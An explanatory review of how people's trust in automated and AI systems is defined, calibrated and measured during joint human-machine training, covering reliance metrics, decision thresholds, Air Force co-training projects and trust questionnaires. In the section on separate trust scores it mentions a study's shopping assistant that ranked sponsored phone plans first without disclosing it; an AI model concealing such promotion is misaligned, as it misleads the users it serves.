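# Human Trust in Machines During Joint Training: Models, Metrics and Repair

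## What trust in a machine means when person and machine train together

Trust in a machine is a person's attitude that the machine will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and failure could harm them. This definition comes almost word for word from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research in psychology, sociology and organisational studies. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a survey of the field, still gives it as the widely accepted definition.

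People sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little, and Lee and See list damaging examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of the controllers' potential benefit.

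Those machines were finished and in service. The judgement is harder when the person and the machine are both still learning the task and practise it together.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the machine's output or letting it act. Lee and See argue that trust is an attitude and so cannot be inferred directly from reliance, though some researchers have defined trust as a behaviour. Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator who trusts the automation may still have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in their own skill.

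How much a person uses a machine doesn't always reflect how much they trust it. A driver who thinks her satnav is excellent may still leave it off for a ten-minute trip because typing in the address is a nuisance. A month later, lost at night in a foreign town, she may follow a hire car's satnav that she distrusts because it has already sent her down one dead end, since her phone is flat and she has no map.

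Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who give the other standard definition in their work on trust within organisations, describe the same thing between colleagues. An employee can act as if he trusts a co-worker when he doesn't, because a powerful manager would punish the co-worker for any harm done. This is a problem for anyone who runs training under orders, because trainees who have to use the machine will use it even if they don't trust it, and the log will look the same as if they did.

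Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares this definition with trust as an attitude, reconciles the two: people weigh their attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is their intention. On that account, someone could let a machine decide in a simulator but refuse to let it decide on a live mission, with no change of attitude. Training usually happens where the stakes are low, so behaviour in training may suggest more trust in the machine than people would show when the stakes are higher.

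### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Trustworthiness is how much the machine deserves trust, which depends mainly on how reliably it does the task. Calibration is how closely the person's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness. Overtrust is more trust than the machine deserves, and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") is less. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, where people rely on the machine when they shouldn't, and undertrust to disuse, where they turn down help it could have given them.

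Take an analyst who works with an image detector, a program that judges whether a picture contains some object of interest. At first the detector is right 70% of the time. After retraining it is right 95% of the time. If the analyst expects nine correct answers in ten during the early weeks, she overtrusts it, and if she checks nothing she passes on about 30 errors in every 100 images. If she still expects 70% after the retraining, she undertrusts it and spends her afternoons rechecking work with about 5 errors in 100. (An attitude doesn't really come in percentages. Treating her expectation as a number is a convenience, and how much trust she ought to have also depends on what each kind of error costs.)

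Trust can match a machine's average accuracy and still be wrong for particular conditions. Suppose half the images show daylight scenes and half show night scenes. The early detector is right on 95% of the daylight images and 45% of the night images, which averages to 70%. An analyst who expects 70% everywhere is perfectly calibrated on average, but she undertrusts the detector by 25 points on daylight images and overtrusts it by 25 points on night images. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to particular functions or parts of the machine. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. If the detector improves from 70% to 95% and the analyst's expectation rises only from 75% to 78%, her resolution is poor.

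According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, the point of studying trust is to calibrate it. Higher trust scores at the end of a course are therefore an improvement only if trust was too low before, or if the machine got better.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reviewed the characteristics that earlier writers had given as reasons to trust someone, and found that three kept coming up.

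- **Ability** is the set of skills that lets the trusted party perform in some particular domain. It does not spread. A colleague whom everyone trusts with technical analysis may be the last person they would send to call an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is how far the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit in it. The authors' example is a mentor who helps a protégé for no outside reward.
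- **Integrity** is the trusting person's perception that the other party keeps to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Consistent past behaviour counts towards it, as does a match between words and deeds.

Mayer and colleagues were describing trust in people, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites evidence that trust in technology may differ. Ability applies easily to a detector, but benevolence does not, because a detector has no motives. Benevolence probably has to refer to the people who built it, since an analyst can sensibly wonder whether they tuned it for her work or for a sales demonstration. Integrity becomes something like consistency, for example whether the detector treats similar pictures alike and whether its stated confidence matches its hit rate. Lee and See describe automation by its performance, process and purpose, which correspond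 fairly well to ability, integrity and benevolence and sound less odd when applied to software.

In practice, engineers mostly work on ability. Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Wires Crossed in A Digital World*, limit their study of a recommendation system to trust in its competence. They point out that even this kind of trust can be distorted by factors unrelated to the machine. A user whose document won't print may blame the computer when the internet connection is at fault, and so trust the computer less even though its ability hasn't changed.

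Before the analyst has seen the detector do anything, her trust depends largely on how readily she trusts in general. Mayer and colleagues call this propensity to trust and treat it as a stable trait. Two trainees can therefore start the same course with quite different levels of trust, and a measurement taken only at the end can't separate that initial difference from the effect of training.

### Why training together makes trust harder

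Co-training is training in which a person and a machine practise a task together and both may learn. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced an unrelated machine-learning method of the same name, which trains two models, each on a different view of the same data, such as the words on a web page and the words in links pointing to it.

Changes in the machine's reliability complicate trust dynamics, the way trust changes from one interaction to the next. Suppose the analyst learns the truth about every image and keeps an accurate tally. After 100 images from the old detector and 20 from the retrained one, which is 95% accurate, her tally will be about 89 right out of 120, or 74%. That is 21 points too low for the retrained detector. She could count only the last ten images, but a sample that small is strongly affected by chance. If errors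 fall at random, about one in twelve batches of ten will contain two or more errors, making a 95% detector look 80% accurate or worse.

The person's skill also changes. Suppose an analyst working alone is right on 60% of images when she starts, the detector is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no call, the detector is right about 61% of the time, so she does better to defer to it. Months later, she is right on 90% of images. The detector is now right in only about 21% of their disagreements, so she should usually overrule it. She should rely on the detector much less than before, even though it is just as trustworthy.

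When a person and a machine train together, each adapts to the other. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes trust as a mental model that a person builds over many interactions. In its simplest form, the model is a function *m: x → {T, F}* that represents whether the person trusts the machine to be right on each input *x*. An accurate model is valuable, but an update to the machine can make it inaccurate.

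The analyst, for example, has learned to accept the detector's results on daylight images without checking them and to check its results on night images. Retraining brings the detector to 99% accuracy at night and 91% by day, which averages to the promised 95%. The detector is far better overall than it was, but until she changes her habit, more of its mistakes get past her. She now accepts errors on 9% of daylight images, up from 5%, and carefully inspects night images that hardly need it.

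The analyst can also influence the detector. If the engineers retrain it on the labels she accepts, it learns from every wrong label she accepts through overtrust. Misplaced trust leads to misuse of the machine in ordinary automation, but in co-training it can also make the machine worse.

### The Air Force topic of 2021

The US Air Force set out a programme of work on these problems in topic AF212-D005, *Behavioral Models, Methods & Metrics for Trust Establishment, Maintenance, and Repair*. It issued the topic on 21 April 2021 under a federal scheme that funds research by small companies, and the contract-listing site HigherGov carries the full text. People and autonomous systems usually trained separately and came together for the mission. The Air Force wanted them to train together from the start, on increasingly complex tasks, so that each would be exposed to the other's strengths, weaknesses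 and style of communication.

It asked companies for models, methods and metrics:

- Behavioural or cognitive models of the human-like capacities that theory links to trust. Examples were common ground (the shared knowledge and assumptions that make communication efficient) and learning at the human partner's pace.
- Methods of co-training, with tests to demonstrate both two-way trust and better performance.
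- Metrics, objective and subjective, that capture how trust forms, lasts and recovers, and how it relates to performance on the task.

Two-way trust means that the machine also estimates when to depend on the person. A trust violation is a failure or other act by the machine that lowers trust, and repair is anything the machine or its operators do to restore that trust. The Air Force wanted examples of failures as well as successes.

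Each proposal could receive at most $1.5 million over 18 months, including three months for reporting. The Air Force wanted development "beyond basic science and research", so for the final demonstration companies had to show how their system would scale, who else in government would buy it, how it would fit with other systems and how they would sustain it. They also had to evaluate it against objectives from their own feasibility study. None of these requirements is a measure of trust, so a company could apparently meet them all without showing that anybody's trust had become more accurate.

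### TRUST'M and COEUS

Two projects addressed this theme. COEUS carries the topic's number. TRUST'M is described in the same terms as the topic, as establishing, maintaining and repairing trust, but the company's announcement gives no topic number.

TRUST'M is a project of Aptima, a Massachusetts company, and Cleotilde Gonzalez's group at Carnegie Mellon University. In the plan described in the 2022 award abstract, on the award-tracking site inknowvation, an intelligence analyst works with ALFRED, an assistant that recommends items to read in answer to a commander's questions. The analyst saves the useful items and rejects the rest. TRUST'M uses these choices to estimate how competent the analyst thinks ALFRED is, with a model from instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from remembered experiences. It compares that estimate with its own assessment of ALFRED's real competence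 and, if the two differ, changes ALFRED's behaviour to bring the analyst's trust into the right range. The plan also covered the analyst's trust in the machine's intent, which is closer to benevolence than to ability, and the machine's trust in the analyst.

Aptima's *‘TRUST’M’ models human-machine trust to establish, maintain, and repair trust*, which announced that the company had completed the $1 million award, repeats much of the abstract. It says Aptima developed the system, but still describes the central loop in the future tense: "when fully instantiated", TRUST'M "will track" the user and adjust. It includes no measurements. The nearest published work is a study of the ALFRED assistant by Chaparro Osman and colleagues, all at Aptima. They began by walking two people through a PowerPoint mock-up that recommended four good articles and two poor ones. Both people tended to open the good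 articles before deciding and to reject the poor ones unopened. This is useful for designing an interface, but a sample of two is too small to establish whether a system calibrates trust.

COEUS came from Galois, a company in Portland, Oregon, with Eric Davis as principal investigator. inknowvation's *COEUS* record lists an award of $999,983 from January 2022 to July 2023. Galois assumed that people judge a technology by interdependence, meaning who needs whom for which part of the task. It planned to give the machine logs, decision graphs and tables of these dependencies so that the human partner could observe, predict and direct what it did. Finally, it planned to use an Air Force simulator to compare the trust and performance of teams that had trained together with those of teams that had trained in the traditional way. The teams would handle air traffic encounters and identify aircraft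 near an air base.

The comparison most useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for co-training does not seem to be public. *Leveraging Manifold Learning and Relationship Equity Management for Symbiotic Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Dey, Karvonen and colleagues, 2023), a Galois paper with Davis among its authors, uses much of the same language as the COEUS plan. It describes a machine partner that, before each exercise, estimates its own likely score, the team's likely score and how much further training would help, and then reviews the outcome with the person afterwards. Dey and colleagues cite Air Force experience with teams for the benefits of co-training, and "theorize" that these benefits extend to people paired with machines. They planned tests with human subjects for "the coming months".

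Neither TRUST'M nor COEUS appears to have published outcome results. Both are plans with some software and design work done, so neither is evidence that co-training builds accurate trust.

The Air Force has since continued this work under the name "co-learning". *Fight's On!* (2025), a magazine of the Air Force Research Laboratory division that does the research, describes Oko, a simulated task in which people and machine-learning models classify the orbits of spacecraft while the software records what both do. The laboratory ran a first test of human performance with Ohio State University in March 2025 and a second experiment, which fed human input to the models in real time, in February 2026. It was still developing metrics for co-learning, more than four years after the 2021 topic asked for metrics of trust. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the chief technology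 officer of a company that makes counter-drone weapons told an Air Force conference in September 2026 that the challenge was still "building that trust", for crews who may have only seconds to decide.

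## How much trust is the right amount

A trainer needs a target for trust before training starts, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in trust was an improvement. The target depends on how serious the consequences of mistakes are.

### The break-even reliability

Suppose relying on the detector earns the analyst 10 points when it is right and loses her 40 when it is wrong, while examining the image herself earns her 4 on average. If the detector is right with probability *p*, relying on it earns 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) on average. This equals 4 when 50*p* = 44, so the break-even reliability is 0.88.

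Her detector's accuracy crosses that threshold during training. At 70% accuracy, relying on it loses 5 points per image, so she should do the work herself. At 95%, relying on it earns 7.5 points per image, so she should leave the work to the detector. A trainer who counts reliance as success throughout training will therefore score the wrong behaviour as correct for part of it.

The 4 points combine her skill with her effort. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, separate the two. In their model, a person who solves the task alone faces the same reward and penalty as one who relies on the machine, but also pays a cost for the effort. An analyst who is right on 90% of images earns 9 − 4 = 5 points, and one point's worth of effort leaves her with 4. In general she should rely on the machine when

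*p* ≥ *a* − *c* / (*G* + *L*)

where *a* is her own accuracy, *c* the cost of effort, *G* the gain from a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. For her that is 0.90 − 1/50, or 0.88 again. The model assumes that she is equally accurate on every case and that the machine's stated confidence is correct, neither of which is likely to hold exactly.

Her break-even reliability also rises with her skill. When she started, at 60%, working alone lost her 11 points per image and her break-even reliability was 0.58, so she did better to rely on the 70% detector. Both choices lost points, so she should have passed the image to someone else if she could. During training, the points for working alone should probably include the value of what she learns by trying, which raises how reliable the machine must be before she should rely on it.

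Because deciding for herself takes effort, the break-even point lies slightly below her own accuracy, so she can be better off accepting answers from a detector that is a little worse than she is. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) treat this as a fault in how organisations reward the work. That seems right if the organisation cares only about accuracy. If it also values her time, accepting slightly worse answers may be worthwhile.

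Their remedy is a bonus for solving a case correctly without the machine, equal to the effort required, measured in points, divided by the person's accuracy. For this analyst, it is about 1.1 points. They tested bonuses on 180 people who classified distorted images with AI advice. A bonus that applied only where the AI had low confidence reduced overreliance and improved the team's results. When every image carried the same bonus, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. Incentives can also cause underreliance. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) calculates that workers whose evaluators see and penalise reliance do best for themselves by ignoring some advice that would have made them more accurate.

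An error in trust does harm only when it leads someone to make the wrong choice about using the machine, so a small error can do more harm than a large one. An analyst who thinks the early detector is right 80% of the time overtrusts it by ten points but loses nothing, because she still works alone. If she puts the retrained detector at 87%, she undertrusts it by only eight points, but she turns down its help and loses 3.5 points on every image. However a trainer elicits these estimates, the trainer should first check whether they lead to the right choice.

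### Right on average and wrong case by case

A single break-even figure is crude when the machine's reliability varies. The early detector is 95% reliable by day and 45% reliable at night. Relying on it for every image loses 5 points per image, and never relying on it earns 4, but relying on it only by day earns 5.75. An analyst who knew only its exact average reliability, 70%, would switch it off and miss the gain from using it by day.

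The person using the detector can easily see whether it is daylight, but within a condition she has to judge from the image and the detector's answer whether it is right this time. For single cases, resolution is the ability to tell when the machine is right from when it is wrong. Many researchers call this discrimination.

Suppose the detector gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no images right. The analyst knows this and accepts 70 of its answers and reverses 30, so her rate of reliance matches its accuracy. If the 30 she reverses are the 30 errors, she ends with 100 right answers. If she reverses 30 at random, she can expect 58, which is worse than the 70 she would get by accepting everything. If she accepts all the errors and reverses 30 correct answers, she gets 40. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) contains the same calculation for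 a machine that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who accepts two-thirds of its answers. The team's accuracy can then be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

A machine's own confidence may not help a person much in deciding which of its answers to trust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) notes that a language model's confidence can match its average error rate without showing which answers are wrong. In a simulation with a typical ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

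### Two scores for reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure this ability from behaviour. The person answers first, then sees the machine's advice, then gives a final answer. Two scores come out of this:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the machine's answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right.
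- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong.

Both scores leave out cases where the machine merely confirms the first answer, because nobody can tell from those whom the person relied on.

Suppose the analyst and a late version of the detector, now 85% accurate, judge the same 100 images. They agree on 60 and are right about 55 of those. Of the 40 disagreements, the detector is right in 30 and the analyst in 10. She switches to the detector's answer in 21 of the 30, which gives a relative AI reliance of 0.70, and keeps her own answer in 4 of the 10, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0.40. A colleague starts with the same answers but switches more selectively.

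| | Analyst | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the detector | 87% | 87% |
| Relative AI reliance | 21 of 30 (0.70) | 27 of 30 (0.90) |
| Relative self-reliance | 4 of 10 (0.40) | 10 of 10 (1.00) |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 92% |

The analyst and her colleague have the same agreement rate. But the detector alone scores 85%, so the analyst would have done better to accept all its advice, while her colleague scores comfortably higher than the detector. Counting only how often the analyst ends up agreeing with correct advice doesn't help much. She does so on 76 of 85 images, or 89%, but she had already got 55 of those 76 right.

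The sum of the two scores shows how well someone tells right advice from wrong. Someone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong has scores that sum to 1. The analyst switches to right advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 60% of the time, so her sum is 1.10 (0.70 + 0.40), which means she barely tells them apart.

The same calculation suggests a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The control group, which saw advice without explanations, scored 29.59% on relative AI reliance and 71.87% on relative self-reliance. This means they switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the self-reliance score as a sign that people could spot wrong advice, but the two similar rates look more like a general reluctance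 to switch. A second group, for whom the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, did better, switching to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. However, neither group did significantly better with advice than without it.

Later results on explanations are no more encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but there was no sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so a trainer who tracked only the first measure would have reported a success.

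Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, split the loss into the part that comes from relying too often or too seldom and the part that comes from relying in the wrong cases. The analyst switched in 27 of 40 disagreements, when 30 would have been ideal. If she had picked those 27 perfectly, she would have got 37 of the 40 right, as her colleague did. She got 25, so she lost 3 answers by relying too little and 12 by relying in the wrong cases. Raising her trust would therefore leave most of the loss unaddressed.

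Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they re-analysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. People relied on the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. Perfect selection is a harsh standard because some errors leave no visible sign, and the study's main benchmark comes close to assuming hindsight. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more lenient benchmark.

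The scores need many cases to be reliable. If the analyst's true rate of resisting wrong advice were 0.60, she would score 0.40 or lower on ten cases about one time in six. A more accurate machine gives wrong advice less often, so the test needs more images. If the detector is right 95% of the time, the analyst is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the analyst will be right and the detector wrong on only 4 or 5 images in 100, so ten such cases take about 220 images. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found no consensus on the metrics. A trainer should therefore choose the scores and the number of test images before seeing any results.

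### When giving the machine less weight helps

The analyst and the detector may rely on the same cues, in which case they are not the separate sources of evidence assumed so far. Suppose both judge partly by a vehicle's shadow. In one image the shadow is misleading, but the analyst gets the answer right because other details outweigh it. The detector depends heavily on the shadow and gives the opposite answer. If the analyst treats that answer as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice and may change a right answer to a wrong one.

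Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The person and the AI each see some cues about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the outset. Each adds up the cues into a log-likelihood ratio, *ℓ*<sub>H</sub> for the person and *ℓ*<sub>A</sub> for the AI, which is positive when the evidence favours yes and negative when it favours no. The overlap *λ* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

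Someone who completely ignores the overlap answers yes when *ℓ*<sub>H</sub> + *βℓ*<sub>A</sub> is above zero. Kong and colleagues call *β* trust, but it is a weight on evidence, so it is closer to reliance than to an attitude. At *β* = 1, the person adds the AI's evidence without scaling it up or down. The model assumes that the AI passes on all its evidence and that the person knows how capable each of them is.

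Let *τ*<sub>H</sub> be the person's capability and *τ*<sub>A</sub> the AI's. Each grows with the number of cues and the strength of each cue. Either party working alone is right with probability Φ(√(*τ*/2)), where *τ* is that party's capability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Taking the advice at face value makes the person less accurate than working alone if the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person already knows, specifically when *λ* is above one half and *τ*<sub>A</sub> is below (2*λ* − 1)*τ*<sub>H</sub>.

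The best weight for someone who ignores the overlap follows from a step in one of the paper's proofs:

*β*\* = *τ*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *λ*) / (*τ*<sub>H</sub> − *λτ*<sub>A</sub>)

With some overlap, this value is below 1 when the AI is weaker than the person and above 1 when the AI is stronger. So undertrust helps only when the AI is weaker, and the same mistake calls for overtrust when the AI is stronger.

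If the 90% analyst already has 80% of the early 70% detector's evidence, taking its advice at face value lowers her accuracy from 90.0% to 89.4%. Giving the advice the best weight, about 0.23, brings her to 90.1%. After the retraining, the detector is stronger than she is. If half its evidence overlaps with hers, the best weight is about 2.8, which brings her to 95.3%, compared with 94.9% at face value. These differences are small, and in this model taking the advice at face value never lowers a person's accuracy by more than about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone.

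MIT's announcement of the work, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), overstates the danger by saying that a team will do worse than either partner alone when overlap is high and strongly neglected. The paper's main theorem rules this out, because a team that does worse than the person alone still does better than the AI alone. The announcement also compares the problem to an echo chamber. But in a yes-or-no task with one adviser, agreement adds evidence for the answer the person already favors, so it makes them more confident without changing their answer.

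When a team has more than one AI adviser, an adviser that agrees with a wrong answer can make the team more likely to miss correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with several AI systems and missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice, but they missed 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer.

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, advice raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, but people gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. This lowered accuracy with GPT-4o, where the team scored 85.1% and the model alone scored 88.4%. People followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, and a simulated rule that followed it in 92%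 raised the team's score to 87.7%. A rule built the same way for Llama-3.1-8b scored 1.4 points lower than the real people did, probably because people could read the model's answers and judge its reasoning.

The model predicts that undertrust can be useful, but so far none of this evidence shows it helping anyone. The measured overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, although a second method reversed the order, giving 0.48 and 0.37. The data also ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely, but didn't show how much of it they noticed. When people give a machine too little weight, the cause may not be their opinion of the machine. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people underused AI predictions in fact-checking more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because of their opinion of the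 AI.

Calibrated trust therefore remains a sound goal for the analyst's beliefs about the detector. She can know exactly how reliable it is and still give its answer less weight because she has already seen most of its evidence. To correct her double-counting, it would be better to teach her which cues the detector uses than to understate its reliability. A low opinion of the detector would make her decisions worse once it became more accurate than she was. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who allows correctly for the overlap does best by taking the AI's evidence at face value.

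Joint training could make the overlap worse. If the engineers keep retraining the detector on labels the analyst has accepted, it will probably come to depend on more of the cues she already uses. Kong and colleagues recommend training the machine on what the person tends to miss instead.

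## Measuring trust by questions, choices and body signals

Trainers who set a target for trust must then measure how close people are to it, but trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues, groups the methods into three types, which are asking people, watching what they do, and recording signals from their bodies. Asking is by far the most common. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires.

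### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about "the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are mostly praise, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

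Experts who reviewed the scale for George Mason University's database of questionnaires found that it met only 6 of 13 guidelines for building a scale. Jian and colleagues didn't define trust and reported no test of the scale's reliability or validity. They tested single words and then turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

Scharowski and colleagues eventually tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car that either worked perfectly or failed badly. In one failure, the chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The scale easily separated the good machines from the bad ones, but a single score fitted the data poorly. If trust and distrust were opposite ends of one line, the average positive and average negative ratings would have a correlation close to −1. Jian and colleagues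 had reported about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues found −0.70, and they advise keeping the two averages separate as a trust score and a distrust score.

Two people can get the same single score for very different reasons. Suppose a new trainee knows nothing about the image detector and gives every statement a 3. Reversing her ratings of the negative statements turns them into 5s, so her single score is 3.83. An experienced analyst has learned that the detector is excellent by day and poor at night. She averages 5 on the positive statements and 5.8 on the negative ones, so her single score is also 3.83. The trainee needs more practice with the detector, but the analyst may already judge it correctly.

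The case for scoring trust and distrust separately isn't conclusive. As Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge, some people misread negative statements or skim past them, which can make those statements cluster together even if distrust is just low trust. Their two-score model also missed one of their own standards for a good fit, with an error index of 0.103 against a limit of 0.06. Still, a trainer loses nothing by keeping the scores separate, and anyone who wants a single score can calculate it later.

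The statement "I am familiar with the system" causes a problem specific to training, because familiarity rises during almost any course. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found that ratings of this statement correlated only weakly with the rest of the scale, at 0.33 to 0.39. If a trainee's rating of it goes from 1 to 7 and her other ratings stay the same, her trust score rises by 0.86 points, which a trainer could easily mistake for success.

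*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the survey's scale is skewed towards positive ratings. A score just above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that someone trusts a machine. If the skew is roughly constant, it cancels out when a trainer compares an analyst's score with that analyst's earlier scores, so changes in the score are safer to interpret than the score itself.

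Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the questionnaires they use, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily undo the validation. Trainers should therefore avoid rewording the questions.

Other questionnaires measure separate kinds of trust. In Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, people rate how well 16 descriptions fit a machine. The descriptions fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two groups concern performance, and the last two concern moral character, which is close to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity. People can also answer that a description doesn't apply to the machine, which is useful when they are asked, for example, whether an image detector is sincere.

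Separate scores can help a trainer find out why trust has fallen. McGrath and colleagues described a shopping assistant that put sponsored phone plans at the top of its list without saying so. General trust scores were lower for this assistant than for an honest one, and also lower for an assistant that gave bad advice. A low general score doesn't distinguish these two problems, which need quite different remedies. For the analyst, the moral questions are worth asking only if she has some reason to doubt the people who built the detector.

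### Short scales and single ratings

An analyst who rated 12 items after each of 100 images, at four seconds per item, would spend 80 minutes on the ratings. McGrath and colleagues note that the interruptions may also affect how people work with the machine. Researchers therefore tend to give the full scale only at the end of a session, so they cannot see how trust rose and fell during it.

McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to three statements: that the person is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable, and that they can trust it. In one of their tests, people read about an assistant that had given either good or bad advice. Ratings on the short scale averaged 5.22 for the good assistant and 2.66 for the bad one, compared with 5.05 and 3.45 on the full scale. The short version was at least as sensitive, probably because it leaves out statements whose ratings barely change. It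 also predicted whether people said they would use the assistant. But people stated these intentions after reading a short description of an imaginary product, and nobody in the study had to rely on an assistant.

A single rating is even faster. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people used an automated aid to recognise images they had seen earlier, and rated their trust on a sliding scale after each of 40 trials. This gives researchers 40 measurements of each person's trust over time, instead of the one they would get from a final questionnaire.

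Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, took single ratings in an F-16 simulator. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences and had to tell real targets from decoys. A tablet in the cockpit showed the system's confidence that each target was real, along with a trust rating from 1 to 5 that started blinking if the pilot hadn't touched it for 45 seconds. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the advice was good, at least to begin with, and 2.37 in missions where it started badly. (These averages gave more weight to ratings that people entered soon after learning whether they had been right.)

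The cockpit rating correlated at 0.59 with a longer questionnaire after each mission, so the two share only about a third of their variation. How often people followed the system's recommendations correlated at 0.48 with the questionnaire but not significantly with the cockpit rating. People may have given the cockpit rating less thought because they had to answer on a blinking tablet during a simulated attack. Researchers also word single ratings differently from study to study, and with only one question they can't check whether a person's answers are consistent.

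Questionnaires of any length can't measure calibration on their own, because trust scores and machine accuracy use different units. No one can say whether a trust score of 5.5 out of 7 is too high for a detector that is right 95% of the time. The trainer also needs to ask a question with a checkable answer, such as how many of the next 100 daylight images the detector will get right. The answer measures an expectation, which is only part of trust, but the trainer can compare it with the detector's actual results.

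### What people do with the machine's answers

Behaviour needs no questions, so a trainer can record it continuously. There are several common measures.

- Acceptance is the share of the machine's answers that a person uses unchanged.
- Override is the share that the person rejects and replaces.
- Intervention is how often the person steps in while the machine is acting, for example to stop or redirect it.
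- Checking is how often the person inspects the evidence before deciding, and for how long.
- Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their own first estimate towards the machine's.

Weight of advice applies to numerical answers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst counts 40 vehicles in an image, the detector counts 60, and she settles on 45. She has moved her estimate 5 vehicles towards the detector's count, out of a difference of 20, so the weight of the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

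The formula divides by zero if her first estimate equals the advice, and it can give misleading weights if the two are close. If she counts 58, the detector counts 60, and she looks again and settles on 62, the weight is 2, though her estimate has hardly changed. Trainers should decide beforehand to drop cases where the gap is small.

A weight also means little until it is compared with the best weight. If the analyst's first counts are typically off by 20 vehicles and the detector's by 10, and their errors are unrelated and don't lean high or low, the best weight on the detector's count is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8, so her 0.25 is far too low. If she were typically off by 10 and the detector by 20, the best weight would be 0.2, and 0.25 would be about right.

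For yes-or-no answers, the nearest equivalent is how often someone switches to the machine's answer after disagreeing with it. The two reliance scores, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, are calculated from switching rates on right and wrong advice.

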